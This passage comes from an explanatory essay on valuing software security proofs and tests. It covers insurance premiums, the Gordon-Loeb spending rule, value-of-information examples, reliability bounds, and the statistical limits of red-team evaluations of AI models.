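Real firms are somewhere in between, since they know their size and industry but not how bad a breach would be. A producer could therefore use a separate average loss for each kind of customer, which is a better basis for a floor than one average for everyone. Each group would need enough breaches to include the rare large losses.

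### Managers choose what to spend on recovery

Part of a breach's cost depends on how the manager chooses to respond. After the same break-in, one manager might do only what the law requires, while another hires outside investigators and buys two years of credit monitoring for every customer. The average of what managers spend therefore reflects their attitudes to risk, which the preference-free bound was supposed to leave out.

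Suppose a basic response to a breach costs $1 million but leaves a 10% chance of a $5 million lawsuit, while a thorough response costs $2 million and removes that chance. A risk-neutral manager chooses the basic response, which has an expected cost of $1.5 million, and a very cautious manager chooses the thorough one. If half the managers in a survey were very cautious and half were risk-neutral, the average cost would be $1.75 million, and a producer that used this figure as a floor would lose the risk-neutral customers.

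The producer can avoid this by using the expected cost of the cheapest sensible response, including any losses that follow from it, which is $1.5 million in the example. No response has a lower expected cost, so every risk-averse manager would pay at least that much to avoid a certain breach, whichever response they would have chosen. But the analyst has to work out what firms could have done, and a survey of what they spent isn't enough for that.

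### What an insurance premium reveals

Anyone can observe an insurance premium without knowing the buyer's utility function. A defender who can buy full cover against a loss would never pay more than the premium for a proof that eliminates the same loss, because the insurance would protect them just as well. If they would otherwise have bought the insurance, the proof is worth exactly the premium to them, since it saves them that sum for certain.

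The premium has to cover more than the expected loss. Insurers also pay for sales commissions and claims handling, and they need capital for a year in which many customers suffer losses at once. Investors expect a return on that capital. According to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026), AM Best, which rates insurers, put the American market's loss ratio, the share of premiums taken up by losses, at about 53% in 2025.

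This gives a rough range for the value of eliminating an insurable risk. If a defender's premium is $21,750, as in the proposal, and 53% of it covers expected losses, any risk-averse defender would pay between about $11,500 and $21,750 a year to eliminate the risk. The range is the same however risk-averse the defender is, but it depends on the policy covering the whole loss and on the market's loss ratio being right for this firm. One year's losses are also a poor guide to a heavy-tailed risk.

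Premium discounts are even more useful. Suppose an insurer takes $500 a year off the premium of any customer who uses a verified component. A defender who pays $500 a year for the proof has as much money as before, whether or not a breach follows, and a breach is less likely. Everyone who would have bought the policy anyway should therefore be willing to pay at least $500 a year for the proof. Any remaining risk of a breach would normally rule out such a minimum, but it doesn't here because the discount covers the $500 whether or not a breach happens.

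With 10,000 customers over ten years, a producer could recover the $8.7 million cost of the proofs in the proposal from a discount of only $87 per customer per year, or 0.4% of the premium. An insurer would have to believe that the proofs reduce claims by about that much, which is far from certain if attackers can easily switch to another weakness.

Premiums also change for reasons unrelated to a customer's software. Cyber-insurance prices fell by 4% worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to ECO's *Preços dos seguros comerciais no mundo caem 5% no terceiro trimestre* (2026), which attributes the general fall in insurance prices to plentiful capital, cheaper reinsurance and competition. But clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to CNA's *AI advances coincide with sharp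 rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*. A producer that relied on the premium alone might think the risk was shrinking.

### Did the insurance gap last?

Gligor and colleagues based their forecast of a lasting insurance gap on total premiums, which they expected to grow by 18.2% a year. At that rate, worldwide premiums would have grown from $9.5 billion in 2021 to about $21.9 billion in 2026. The research company GlobalData expects $16.6 billion, according to CNA.

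Under the paper's method, slower growth means even fewer firms can get insurance. But S&P Global reports that cyber-insurance prices have been falling since the third quarter of 2023, and Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026) describes abundant capacity and growing competition. When prices fall, insurers collect less money for the same cover, so total premiums are a bad measure of how many firms can buy it.

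The American figures show how far off the method is. Premiums there came to $9.14 billion in 2024, according to Business Insurance's *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally*. If each firm had three breaches at $2.9 million each, that would cover about 1,050 firms. Yet insurers received nearly 50,000 claims that year, and Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* reports about 4.7 million policies in force. More than half were add-ons to other policies, at an average of only $151, but around two million were not.

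Gligor and colleagues' claim about exclusions has better support. TechTarget's *What CIOs need to know about cyber risk insurance issues* reports that policies now commonly exclude attacks by states and failures that spread through a supply chain. Some large firms also go without cover. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Soft Market, Hard Choices*, the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover had tried and failed to finalise a policy before an attack in August 2025 that cost the British economy about £1.9 billion. The retailer Marks & Spencer, attacked that April, was insured and claimed about £100 million.

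Insurance exclusions limit what a producer can learn from premiums. Insurers are reluctant to cover losses from a flaw that affects many customers at once, so a proof may be most valuable against losses that have no market price.

### The 37% rule

In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much a firm should spend on security. It is a well-known attempt to find a general limit on that spending without detailed knowledge of the firm. This limit differs from the kind of bound that Gligor and colleagues want, though the two are easy to confuse.

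Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, sets the model out. Let L be the size of a loss multiplied by the chance that someone attempts the attack, and v the chance that the attempt succeeds. The expected loss is vL. If the firm spends z on security, the chance of success falls to S(z, v), and the firm chooses z to maximise its expected net benefit:

(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

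Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that no finite sum eliminates it. They then examined two families of functions for S. In one of them, the risk shrinks exponentially, so S = v × e^(−az), where a measures how effective the spending is. The best amount to spend is the point where one more dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss:

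z = ln(avL) / a

The optimal spending as a share of the expected loss is ln(x)/x, where x = avL. This share peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when x = e. The firm needs to spend little if security spending is very effective, and should spend nothing if it is very ineffective. The other family has the same ceiling.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling applied to every function that met their conditions. Willemson showed that it doesn't. In his counterexample, spending b eliminates the risk completely, and spending less than b leaves

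S = v × (1 − z/b)^k

The largest possible share is then ((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1). With k = 3 this is 44%, and as k falls towards 2 it approaches 50%. Gordon and Loeb's conditions don't allow the risk to reach zero, but Willemson explains how to adjust the function so that it meets them and still gives the same result. If he also drops a smoothness requirement, k can fall towards 1 and the share approaches 100%. Each dollar then reduces the risk by almost the same amount until the risk reaches zero, so a firm that should spend anything should spend until almost no risk is left.

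The 37% rule suits a proof even less well, because half a proof may be worth very little. If a complete proof eliminates the expected loss and costs 90% of it, a risk-neutral firm should buy the proof. With an expected loss of $8.7 million, the rule would limit spending to $3.2 million, enough to verify 80,000 lines at $40 each. The proposal's example has 217,500 lines, which would cost $8.7 million to verify and still satisfy Lampson's rule.

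Even where the 37% rule holds, it limits only what a firm should spend, and the firm may value protection at much more than it costs. The model also assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, so a producer can't use it to work out what a risk-averse customer would pay.

### Proofs written by AI

The cost of a proof matters to the producer as much as the cost of a breach. The National Academies explain that verification has been expensive because it takes people with rare expertise a long time. Most of the developers had a PhD in a related field or were working towards one. At its release, seL4 had 10,000 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines, most of them written by hand.

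Automation was already reducing this work before modern AI. iFACTS, a British air-traffic control system with 250,000 lines of code, is much larger than the verified systems that Gligor and colleagues mention. Its engineers used a restricted programming language that makes proofs easier, and their tools proved more than 150,000 conditions in about three hours.

In 2025, the National Academies still described much of the work of proof as human-driven. AI models have since become much better at writing formal proofs. The task suits them unusually well because a small program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. A wrong proof wastes computing time, but a sound checker will reject it.

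People still have to get the specification and the assumptions right, so some of the cost remains. Suppose that two-thirds of the $172 a line for the SCION router paid for writing proofs, and that AI made that part free. The cost would fall to about $57 a line, still more than the $40 in the proposal. To get much below $57, AI would also have to make specifications cheaper to write and review.

Verified code can also save money in ways unrelated to breaches. In 2024, Amazon Web Services switched to a verified version of the software that controls access to its customers' data and computers. The new version answers requests three times as fast, according to the National Academies. If that reduces server costs, the saving is practically certain, so it is worth the same to a cautious manager as to a bold one.

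Cheaper proofs limit what a producer can charge, even though a breach would do just as much damage. A defender who has access to the source code and can commission an equivalent proof for $500,000 won't pay the producer more than that, whatever their attitude to risk. For open-source software, AI could lower this limit well below the losses that the proof prevents. Customers would then keep most of the benefit, and a producer that had counted on charging for it might not recover its costs.

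## What a test result is worth to different decision-makers

A test leaves the software as it was, so its value has to come from what the manager does with the result. Economists define the value of information as the expected gain from choosing after the result instead of before it:

value of information = average payoff when choosing after the result − best average payoff when choosing without it

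A test result never has negative value for someone who interprets it correctly, because they can always ignore it. De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that the value is zero exactly when an action that was best before the test stays best after every possible result.

### Ship or fix

A manager is about to ship a system that has a serious flaw with probability 0.2. If the flaw is there, shipping the system will cost $5 million. Rewriting the code removes any such flaw and costs $500,000 whether or not there is one. A test finds the flaw 80% of the time when it exists and never raises a false alarm.

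Without the test, shipping costs $1 million on average, so a risk-neutral manager pays for the fix. With the test, the manager's choice depends on the result:

| Result | Probability | Chance of a flaw | Best action | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16% | 100% | Fix | $500,000 |
| Clean | 84% | 4.8% | Ship | $238,000 |

The average cost with the test is $280,000, so the test is worth $220,000. All of that value comes from the clean result, which lets the manager skip an unnecessary fix. After an alarm, the manager does what they would have done without the test.

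The test also makes the firm less safe. The manager would otherwise have fixed the system and shipped no flaw, but now there is a 4% chance that the system has the flaw, the test misses it and the manager ships it. The manager accepts that chance because, on average, the money saved exceeds the loss from shipping the flaw.

### A manager who fixes either way

A more cautious manager treats the $5 million breach as if it cost $20 million but counts fees and repairs at face value. After a clean result, shipping still carries a 4.8% chance of a breach, which this manager counts as a loss of about $952,000. Since the fix costs $500,000, the manager fixes the system whatever the test finds, so the test is worth nothing to this manager.

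The risk-neutral manager ships when the chance of a flaw is below 10%, and the cautious one only when it is below 2.5%. A clean result lowers the chance from 20% to 4.8%, which crosses one threshold but not the other. The test would have to find about 90% of flaws before a clean result could change the cautious manager's mind:

| Share of flaws the test finds | Value to the risk-neutral manager | Value to the cautious manager |
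|---|---|---|
| 80% | $220,000 | $0 |
| 90% | $310,000 | $10,000 |
| 95% | $355,000 | $205,000 |
| 100% | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The test can be worth nothing even without this simple model of caution. A firm with logarithmic utility would pay about $215,000 for the 80% test if it had $100 million, about $145,000 if it had $10 million, and nothing if it had $5.9 million. With $5.9 million, the firm would have only $900,000 left after a breach, so it wouldn't accept a 4.8% chance of one.

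The lower bound on the test's value over all decision-makers is therefore zero. Every risk-averse manager would fix this system without the test, because fixing is cheaper on average and its cost is certain. Buying the test replaces that certain cost with a gamble, so the most any of them would pay is the average saving, which is the risk-neutral value of $220,000. A producer therefore can't treat that figure as a minimum. The same limit applies to a proof that leaves some chance of an otherwise certain loss.

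A perfect test would be worth something to everyone, but it also has no minimum value that holds for all risk-averse managers. It replaces a certain cost of $500,000 with a 20% chance of the same cost, and however low the price, some risk-averse managers would not pay it for that reduction. No test for this flaw can be worth more than $400,000 to any risk-averse manager, because that is the average amount a perfect test saves on unnecessary fixes.

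A producer can establish a minimum value above zero for a test by limiting the range of managers it considers. If every manager is at least as cautious as a risk-neutral one but weighs the loss no more than 1.5 times as heavily, each would pay at least $120,000 for the 80% test. If the limit is raised to 2.1 times, that minimum falls to zero.

### Caution can raise the value or lower it

In the example, cautious people pay less for the test, even though it protects them from mistakes, but only because the flaw is fairly likely. The table below varies the chance of a flaw and keeps the 80% test and all the costs the same.

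| Chance of a flaw | Value to the risk-neutral manager | Value to the cautious manager |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $72,000 | $312,000 |
| 5% | $180,000 | $280,000 |
| 10% | $360,000 | $60,000 |
| 20% | $220,000 | $0 |
| 40% | $0 | $0 |

Of the probabilities in the table, the test is worth most to the risk-neutral manager at 10%, where shipping and fixing cost the same on average. De Lara and Gossner show that information is most valuable when it settles a choice between equally good options.

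*Risk aversion and the value of diagnostic tests* (Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem in medicine, where a patient may have a disease and the treatment helps the sick but harms the healthy. It proves that the value of a perfect test rises with risk aversion when the disease is rare and falls with it when the disease is common. If the disease is rare, a patient without a test goes untreated, so the test improves the worst outcome by catching the disease. If the disease is common, the patient takes the treatment anyway, so the test improves the best outcome by sparing a healthy person the side effects. Risk-averse people care more about improving the worst outcome. The paper also proves that any two patients value the test equally at only one probability of disease. For the two managers, the equivalent point is a 6.25% chance of a flaw.

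Bleichrodt and colleagues also consider a measure that counts both the better decision and the relief or dismay of learning the result. By that measure, the value of a perfect test always rises with risk aversion. The measure may describe patients well, but a producer couldn't use it to set a price, because a customer who pays before seeing the result will pay only for the better decision.

*Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information* (2013) reaches a similar result for two people who can accept or reject an uncertain investment. If both would reject it without more information, the more risk-averse person values information less. If both would accept it, the more risk-averse person values perfect information more, but may not value partial information more. Shipping the system is like accepting the investment, so the managers fit this pattern. At 2% both would ship and the cautious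 one pays more, while at 20% both would fix and the cautious one pays less.

A simpler rule seems unlikely. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, remarks that counterexamples have disproved many general claims about what makes information valuable. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, looked for changes to a decision that raise the value of every kind of information at every starting belief. Neither more nor less risk aversion does this, except in special cases that a tiny change in the payoffs would eliminate.

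Whitmeyer also shows that a new option can make information less valuable. In his example, a doctor can put an injured hand in a cast or leave it alone. Adding surgery, which is best only if the doctor is confident of a displaced fracture, never reduces the value of information. Adding gentle exercises can reduce it, because they are a reasonable choice for a doctor who is unsure, and a small amount of evidence then doesn't change that choice.

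The same can happen with software. Suppose the manager could also spend $200,000 to release the system to a few closely watched customers, which would limit the loss from a flaw to $1 million. At a 20% chance of a flaw, this option costs $400,000 on average, so the risk-neutral manager would choose it if there were no test. The value of the 80% test then falls from $220,000 to $120,000. To value a test for its customers, a producer would therefore need to know their other options as well as their attitudes to risk.

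*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) shows that every piece of information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another exactly when the first is equivalent to the second plus a separate decision, with the payoffs added together. For example, a risk-neutral firm that uses the same component in two products, and decides separately whether to ship each, would value any test of that component at least as much as if it had only one of the products.

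### Tests that everyone ranks the same way

Managers who disagree about what a test is worth may still agree that it is at least as good as another. In the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell proved that one test is at least as good as a second for every decision-maker, in every decision, exactly when adding random noise to the first test's results could produce the second's.

For example, the 80% test is at least as good as a test that finds 60% of flaws, also without false alarms. Someone could imitate the 60% test by running the 80% test and reporting a random quarter of its alarms as clean. This gives an alarm for 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of flaws and never for a sound system. Nobody can gain from scrambling the results this way, so nobody would prefer the 60% test at the same price. The cautious manager would ignore both tests and so is indifferent between them.

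Most pairs of tests have no such ranking. One example is the 80% test (the "precise" test) and a "sensitive" test that finds 95% of flaws but also raises a false alarm for 40% of sound systems. Adding noise to the sensitive test can't reproduce the precise one, because an alarm from the precise test is always right, while an alarm from the sensitive test may be false. Adding noise to the precise test can't reproduce the sensitive one either, because a clean result from the sensitive test leaves only a 2% chance of a flaw, compared with 4.8% for the precise test.

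| Test | Value to the risk-neutral manager | Value to the cautious manager |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | $220,000 | $0 |
| Sensitive | $195,000 | $45,000 |

The managers face the same system and costs but would buy different tests. A producer who can afford only one test can't tell which is better without knowing something about the customers.

Blackwell's theorem is still useful for planning. If the producer runs an extra test and reports both results, they are at least as useful to every decision-maker as the original result alone, since anyone can ignore the extra one. But the theorem only ranks tests, so the producer can't use it to tell whether the extra test is worth its cost.

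### A ceiling on the difference between two tests

Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) define the informativeness gap in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* to measure how much better one source of information could be than another. They compare predictors, which state a probability for an event such as rain. The gap is the largest advantage in average payoff that one predictor has over another across all decision problems. It would be infinite without some limit on the stakes, so they normalise the problems by letting the payoff from any one action differ by at most 1 between the two outcomes.

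A predictor is calibrated if events to which it gives a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. For two calibrated predictors, the gap of A over B is:

2 × the largest value of [S_A(t) − S_B(t)] for t between 0 and 1

S(t) is the area from 0 to t under the curve that gives the share of predictions at or below each level. The gap of A over B is zero exactly when B is at least as good as A in Blackwell's sense.

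A test result is a prediction of how likely the flaw is to exist. The precise test gives a probability of 4.8% in 84% of cases and 100% in the rest, whereas a manager without a test always predicts 20%. The difference is largest at t = 0.2, where it is 0.84 × (0.2 − 0.0476) = 0.128, and the gap is twice that, 0.256. With $5 million at stake, the test can be worth at most 0.256 × $5 million = $1.28 million.

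That ceiling allows for decisions in which a flaw makes one action more valuable and another less valuable. In this example, the fix costs the same with or without a flaw, so the ceiling is half as high, at $640,000. A risk-neutral manager would pay that much if the fix cost $1 million. The ceiling holds even if the producer doesn't know what a fix would cost the customer.

The producer needs a limit on the stakes as the customer sees them. The cautious manager treats the loss as $20 million, so that manager's ceiling is four times as high. The informativeness gap doesn't depend on the details of the decision, but converting the result into dollars depends on the customer's attitude to risk.

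Depending on the decision-maker, the precise test can be worth up to about 0.20 more than the sensitive one, or up to 0.03 less. Neither figure is zero because Blackwell's theorem can't rank the two tests. A producer who knows nothing about the customers could reasonably choose the precise test, since its worst-case shortfall is much smaller.

Feng and colleagues also allow for predictors that state the wrong probabilities. In their example, it rains half the time. A forecaster who always predicts a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated but useless. A second forecaster is certain and correct 99% of the time. The rest of the time, this forecaster predicts 49% when the true chance is 51%, or the reverse. The second forecaster is miscalibrated but does at least as well as the first in every decision problem.

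However, a test can be worse than no test if the claims about its accuracy are miscalibrated. Suppose a testing company claims that a clean result from the precise test leaves only a 1% chance of a flaw, when the true figure is 4.8%. If the cautious manager believes this, they will ship after a clean result. By their own weighting, their average cost will be $880,000, compared with $500,000 without the test.

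### A complete ranking for some investors

*Entropy and the value of information for investors* (Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano, 2013) shows that every pair of tests can be ranked for a narrower class of decision-makers. These are investors who refuse any investment that could leave them with nothing, and who aren't willing to risk a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. They choose among investments that would at best break even on average without new information, and they can always decline to invest.

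The ranking uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If the possible states have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is:

H = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when one state is certain and highest when all states are equally likely. A test ranks higher if it reduces entropy more on average. At a 20% chance of a flaw, the manager starts with 0.72 bits of entropy. The precise test reduces it by 0.49 bits on average and the sensitive test reduces it by 0.17, so the precise test ranks higher.

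These numbers also imply prices. The investor who would pay most has logarithmic utility, the least risk-averse function in the class, and can place any fair bet on whether the flaw exists. Solving for the price at which this investor is indifferent gives a share of wealth:

1 − 2^(−bits removed)

That is about 29% for the precise test and 11% for the sensitive one. A speculator who could bet against the producer's shares might pay close to these amounts, but a manager who can only ship or fix would not. For a firm with $10 million, 29% is $2.9 million, far above the $400,000 ceiling for any test of this flaw.

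The ranking compares the most that anyone in the class would pay for each test, so individual investors can still disagree with it. For example, the logarithmic firm with $5.9 million would pay nothing for the precise test and about $130,000 for the sensitive one. Its decision fits the conditions, since fixing is its safe choice and shipping is a bet that gains $500,000 with probability 80% and loses $4.5 million otherwise. Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano claim in a 2011 working paper that, for one pair of tests, the higher-ranked test is more valuable to every investor in the class. That claim is too strong, since an investor may have access only to investments that suit the lower-ranked test.

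The ranking also depends on the starting probabilities. Cabrales and colleagues prove that no numerical score based on the same idea can rank tests independently of what the investor believed beforehand. A producer therefore has to agree with customers on how likely a flaw was before testing.

### Penetration tests that guide spending

In the ship-or-fix example, a test shows whether to spend money, but a penetration test can also show where to spend it. Rainer Böhme and Márk Félegyházi model this in *Optimal Information Security Investment with Penetration Testing* (2010).

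In the model, the defender has a system with several components and can protect any of them for a fixed cost per round. The attacker always targets the unprotected component that is cheapest to attack, as long as the loot exceeds the cost of the attack. The defender has a rough idea of which components are weakest but may have the order wrong. Each successful attack reveals the weakest remaining component, which the defender can then protect. A successful penetration test reveals that component before it is attacked.

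Suppose six components are weak enough to attack, each successful attack costs $500,000, and protecting a component costs $20,000 a round. Without tests, the defender discovers each weak component through an attack. With a successful test each round, the defender discovers three through tests and three through attacks, avoiding three attacks. But the defender also pays $50,000 for each test and starts paying for protection earlier.

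| Test | Loss avoided | Fee | Extra protection | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | $500,000 | $50,000 | $120,000 | $330,000 |
| Round 2 | $500,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 | $370,000 |
| Round 3 | $500,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $410,000 |

Each test avoids one attack, but later tests are worth more because they bring forward less spending on protection. Böhme and Félegyházi use this to prove that a defender who starts testing should continue until the system is secure. They cite practitioners who observed that managers often stop after one round instead, because finding some problems gives them a false sense of security.

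Böhme and Félegyházi assume that the defender is risk-neutral, but this assumption doesn't affect the value of testing in their example. Every test succeeds and prevents an attack that was otherwise certain, so each gain is a known sum and a cautious defender would value it equally. If a test might fail, or if nobody knows how many weak components remain, the gain is uncertain and the defender's attitude to risk matters. For tests that may fail, the paper's formula multiplies both the benefit and the fee by the chance of success. It therefore leaves out the fees for failed tests and makes testing look somewhat better than it is.

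The model also assumes, in testing's favor, that the defender always protects whatever a test finds, so a successful test always changes what the defender does. A firm that fixes nothing after a test gets no value from the test.

### How much more checking is worth paying for

After testing something, a firm has to decide whether to test it further. The value of perfect information is an upper limit on what another test is worth, because no real test can be worth more to the same decision-maker than one that removes all the uncertainty.

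In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) calculate this limit for a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. A firm could rely on the model alone, pay £350 per image for a human inspector, or use the model and send only its most serious findings to the inspector. For simplicity, the paper assumes that the inspector never makes a mistake.

The researchers used the model's results from classifying 246 test images to estimate a range of plausible error rates. They found the cheapest method for each possible set of error rates, averaged the resulting costs, and compared this average with the cost of choosing a method immediately. The difference is the most that further testing could save.

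| True state of the weld | Correct in testing | Inspector | Model alone | Model, then inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | 72 of 77 | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Lack of penetration | 60 of 60 | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The last three columns give the expected cost per image, including repairs and failures. The model had caught all sixty cases of lack of penetration, where the weld metal doesn't reach deep enough into the joint. But it could still have a small error rate, and a missed defect could cause a very expensive failure. Testing the model on 100 more images of such welds is worth up to £5,107, because the results might show that it is reliable enough to replace the inspector.

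For sound welds, further testing is worth nothing, even though the model made five mistakes in 77 images. Using the model with an inspector as backup is so much cheaper than the alternatives that no plausible result would change the choice. Di Francesco and colleagues conclude that firms should test where the result could affect a decision, which may not be where they are most uncertain.

A firm can't use the £5,107 directly as a testing budget, because the figure applies to welds that all have the same defect. The firm has to choose a method before it knows which welds are defective, so it would need to calculate the figure for its whole mix of welds.

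Di Francesco and colleagues use average costs, as a risk-neutral firm would, but for these defective welds their limit of £5,107 also applies to every risk-averse firm. Without further testing, the cheapest choice is to use the inspector, which they assume leads to a cost known in advance. A risk-averse firm would therefore pay no more than the average saving, for the same reason as in the ship-or-fix example. If inspectors sometimes miss defects, using one is also a gamble, and a cautious firm might pay more.

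## Measures of security that leave the decision-maker out

The value of a test depends on which defender is deciding, but a tester can measure some things without knowing anything about the defender. These include how often a system fails, how strongly a test result favours one belief over another, and how much an attacker would have to spend to break in. To work out from any of these what a defender would pay for the test, an analyst also needs to know the defender's losses and beliefs, and usually the defender's attitude to risk.

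### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs a program n times on independent inputs and sees no failure. If the program fails with probability p on each run, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper limit on p, the tester looks for the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, the tester can put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, who wanted to know what doctors could conclude from a small trial in which no side effects appeared.

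The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

The rule of three can be applied without judging costs or risk, but it requires many test runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure. A single failure in n runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

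### Faults that survive testing

Most producers see failures during testing and repair the faults that caused them. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) derived a limit for this case. They assumed that engineers repair a fault as soon as it causes a failure, that a repair doesn't change how often the other faults cause failures, and that the mix of inputs stays the same.

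Take a fault that causes λ failures an hour on average. It survives T hours of testing with probability e^(−λT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is:

λ × e^(−λT)

If λ is large, testing has almost certainly exposed the fault. If λ is tiny, the fault is probably still there but seldom matters. The worst case lies in between. The derivative with respect to λ is e^(−λT) × (1 − λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T, and at that point the contribution is 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this, whatever its λ. For a program that started with N faults:

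expected failure rate after T hours ≤ N/(eT)

With 100 faults and 10,000 hours of testing, the limit is about 0.0037 failures an hour, or one every 272 hours. The program reaches it only if each fault causes one failure per 10,000 hours on average. Testing would then have removed about 63 of the faults, and the other 37 would together cause 0.0037 failures an hour.

The limit is usually too pessimistic because real faults have different failure rates. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if these rates were spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the true rate would be about a quarter of the limit. If engineers needed to see each fault cause d failures before they could diagnose it, the limit would be about d times as high.

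They compared the formula with records of real failures. In an experiment on three versions of one program, with 31 faults in total, most of the times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum. The worst exception came from a repair that introduced a new fault. A type of telephone exchange was sometimes more than ten times as reliable as the predicted minimum, but it did worse when engineers installed it at new sites, where customers used it differently.

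The formula suits commodity software because many customers build up hours of use quickly. A product with 1,994 faults, the number of weaknesses that Gligor and colleagues assumed in their larger estimate, would need about 734 years of use before the limit fell to one failure a year for each customer. Ten thousand firms would reach that total in 27 days, if they reported every failure and the producer repaired it for all of them at once. But the producer has to know N, and an estimate of half the true number gives a limit half as high as it should be.

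### What an attacker does to these limits

Both limits apply to failures on the kind of input the tester used. An attacker looks for inputs that cause failures and then uses only those.

A routine might take a 64-bit number and write outside its memory for exactly one value. After three billion clean runs on random numbers, a tester can conclude that the failure rate is below one in a billion. That is correct, since the true rate is about 5 in 10^20. But an attacker who finds the value by reading the code can make the routine fail on the first attempt. Kaur makes the general point that a clean test on one mix of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate under another, because harmful inputs may be very rare in the first mix and make up nearly all of the second.

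Repairing the faults that testing finds doesn't solve this problem. A fault that causes one failure per million hours of ordinary use has a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 hours of testing. It adds almost nothing to the failure rate, so ordinary users can ignore it. The faults that remain after long testing are mostly of this kind, and an attacker can find them by reading the code instead of waiting for an accident. An attacker also has no reason to report a failure, so they can use the same fault against one firm after another.

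A tester could instead count attempted break-ins as the trials. If 30 independent teams of attackers all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the success rate of similar teams. But real attackers may not resemble these teams. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on what testing can establish with a limited budget, points out that attackers may have different information and goals from defenders, and may tolerate more failures.

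The same paper proves that no finite number of attempts can distinguish an impossible task from a very hard one. Suppose a search method can never find one flaw but finds another once in a million attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the chance that the results show any difference between the two is at most 0.1%. Yet an attacker who made a billion attempts would almost certainly find the second flaw.

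A clean test therefore can't establish zero risk, which the floor for all risk-averse defenders requires. For accidental failures, the limits still give a rough ceiling on what a risk-neutral defender would pay to remove the remaining faults. At 0.0037 failures an hour, a system running all year would fail at most about 32 times on average. If each failure cost $1,000, the ceiling would be about $32,000 a year. A risk-averse defender might pay more.

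### The weight of a clean result

A tester can ask how much a result should change someone's mind, instead of limiting the failure rate. Kaur does this for red-team evaluations of AI models, in which testers send prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.

The method compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model gives a harmful answer to a share h of the prompts, which is too many. Under the other, the share is a, which is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For n independent prompts without a harmful answer:

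Λ = [(1 − h)/(1 − a)]^n

Anyone can update on the result by multiplying their odds that the model is unsafe by the likelihood ratio, Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

The table uses 520 prompts, the number in the AdvBench benchmark, and sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated rate. The two hypotheses are equally likely before the test.

| Elevated harm rate | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Probability that the rate is elevated, after a clean result | Chance of a clean result if the rate is elevated |
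|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 7% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 21% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 44% | 59% |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 49% | 95% |

A test of 520 prompts that finds no harmful responses is strong evidence against a 1% harm rate but almost no evidence against a 0.01% rate, since a model with that rate would usually pass. By the rule of three, the result also puts an upper limit on the harm rate of about 0.57%, or one in 174.

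Kaur then turns the formula around to find which harm rates are out of reach. Let τ be the largest likelihood ratio that someone would accept as sufficient evidence of safety, and let r = a/h. If testers can afford at most M prompts, a clean result can meet the standard only when the elevated harm rate is above roughly:

−ln(τ) / [M × (1 − r)]

With 100,000 prompts, r at one half and a modest standard of halving the odds, this boundary is about 1.4 harmful answers per 100,000. Below it, a clean result from any benchmark within that budget can't provide that much evidence. Kaur calls the most that one result can shift someone's belief within a given budget the "evidential ceiling", and admits that the mathematics is elementary. The calculation is useful because it lets a laboratory work out how much evidence a clean result would provide before paying for the test.

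Kaur reports that, at a 1% harm rate, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. However, a model with that rate would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so seeing only one is also evidence of a lower rate, and the ratio does not show that good news outweighs bad news. The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean one stronger, only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Below that range, the harmful answer is the stronger evidence.

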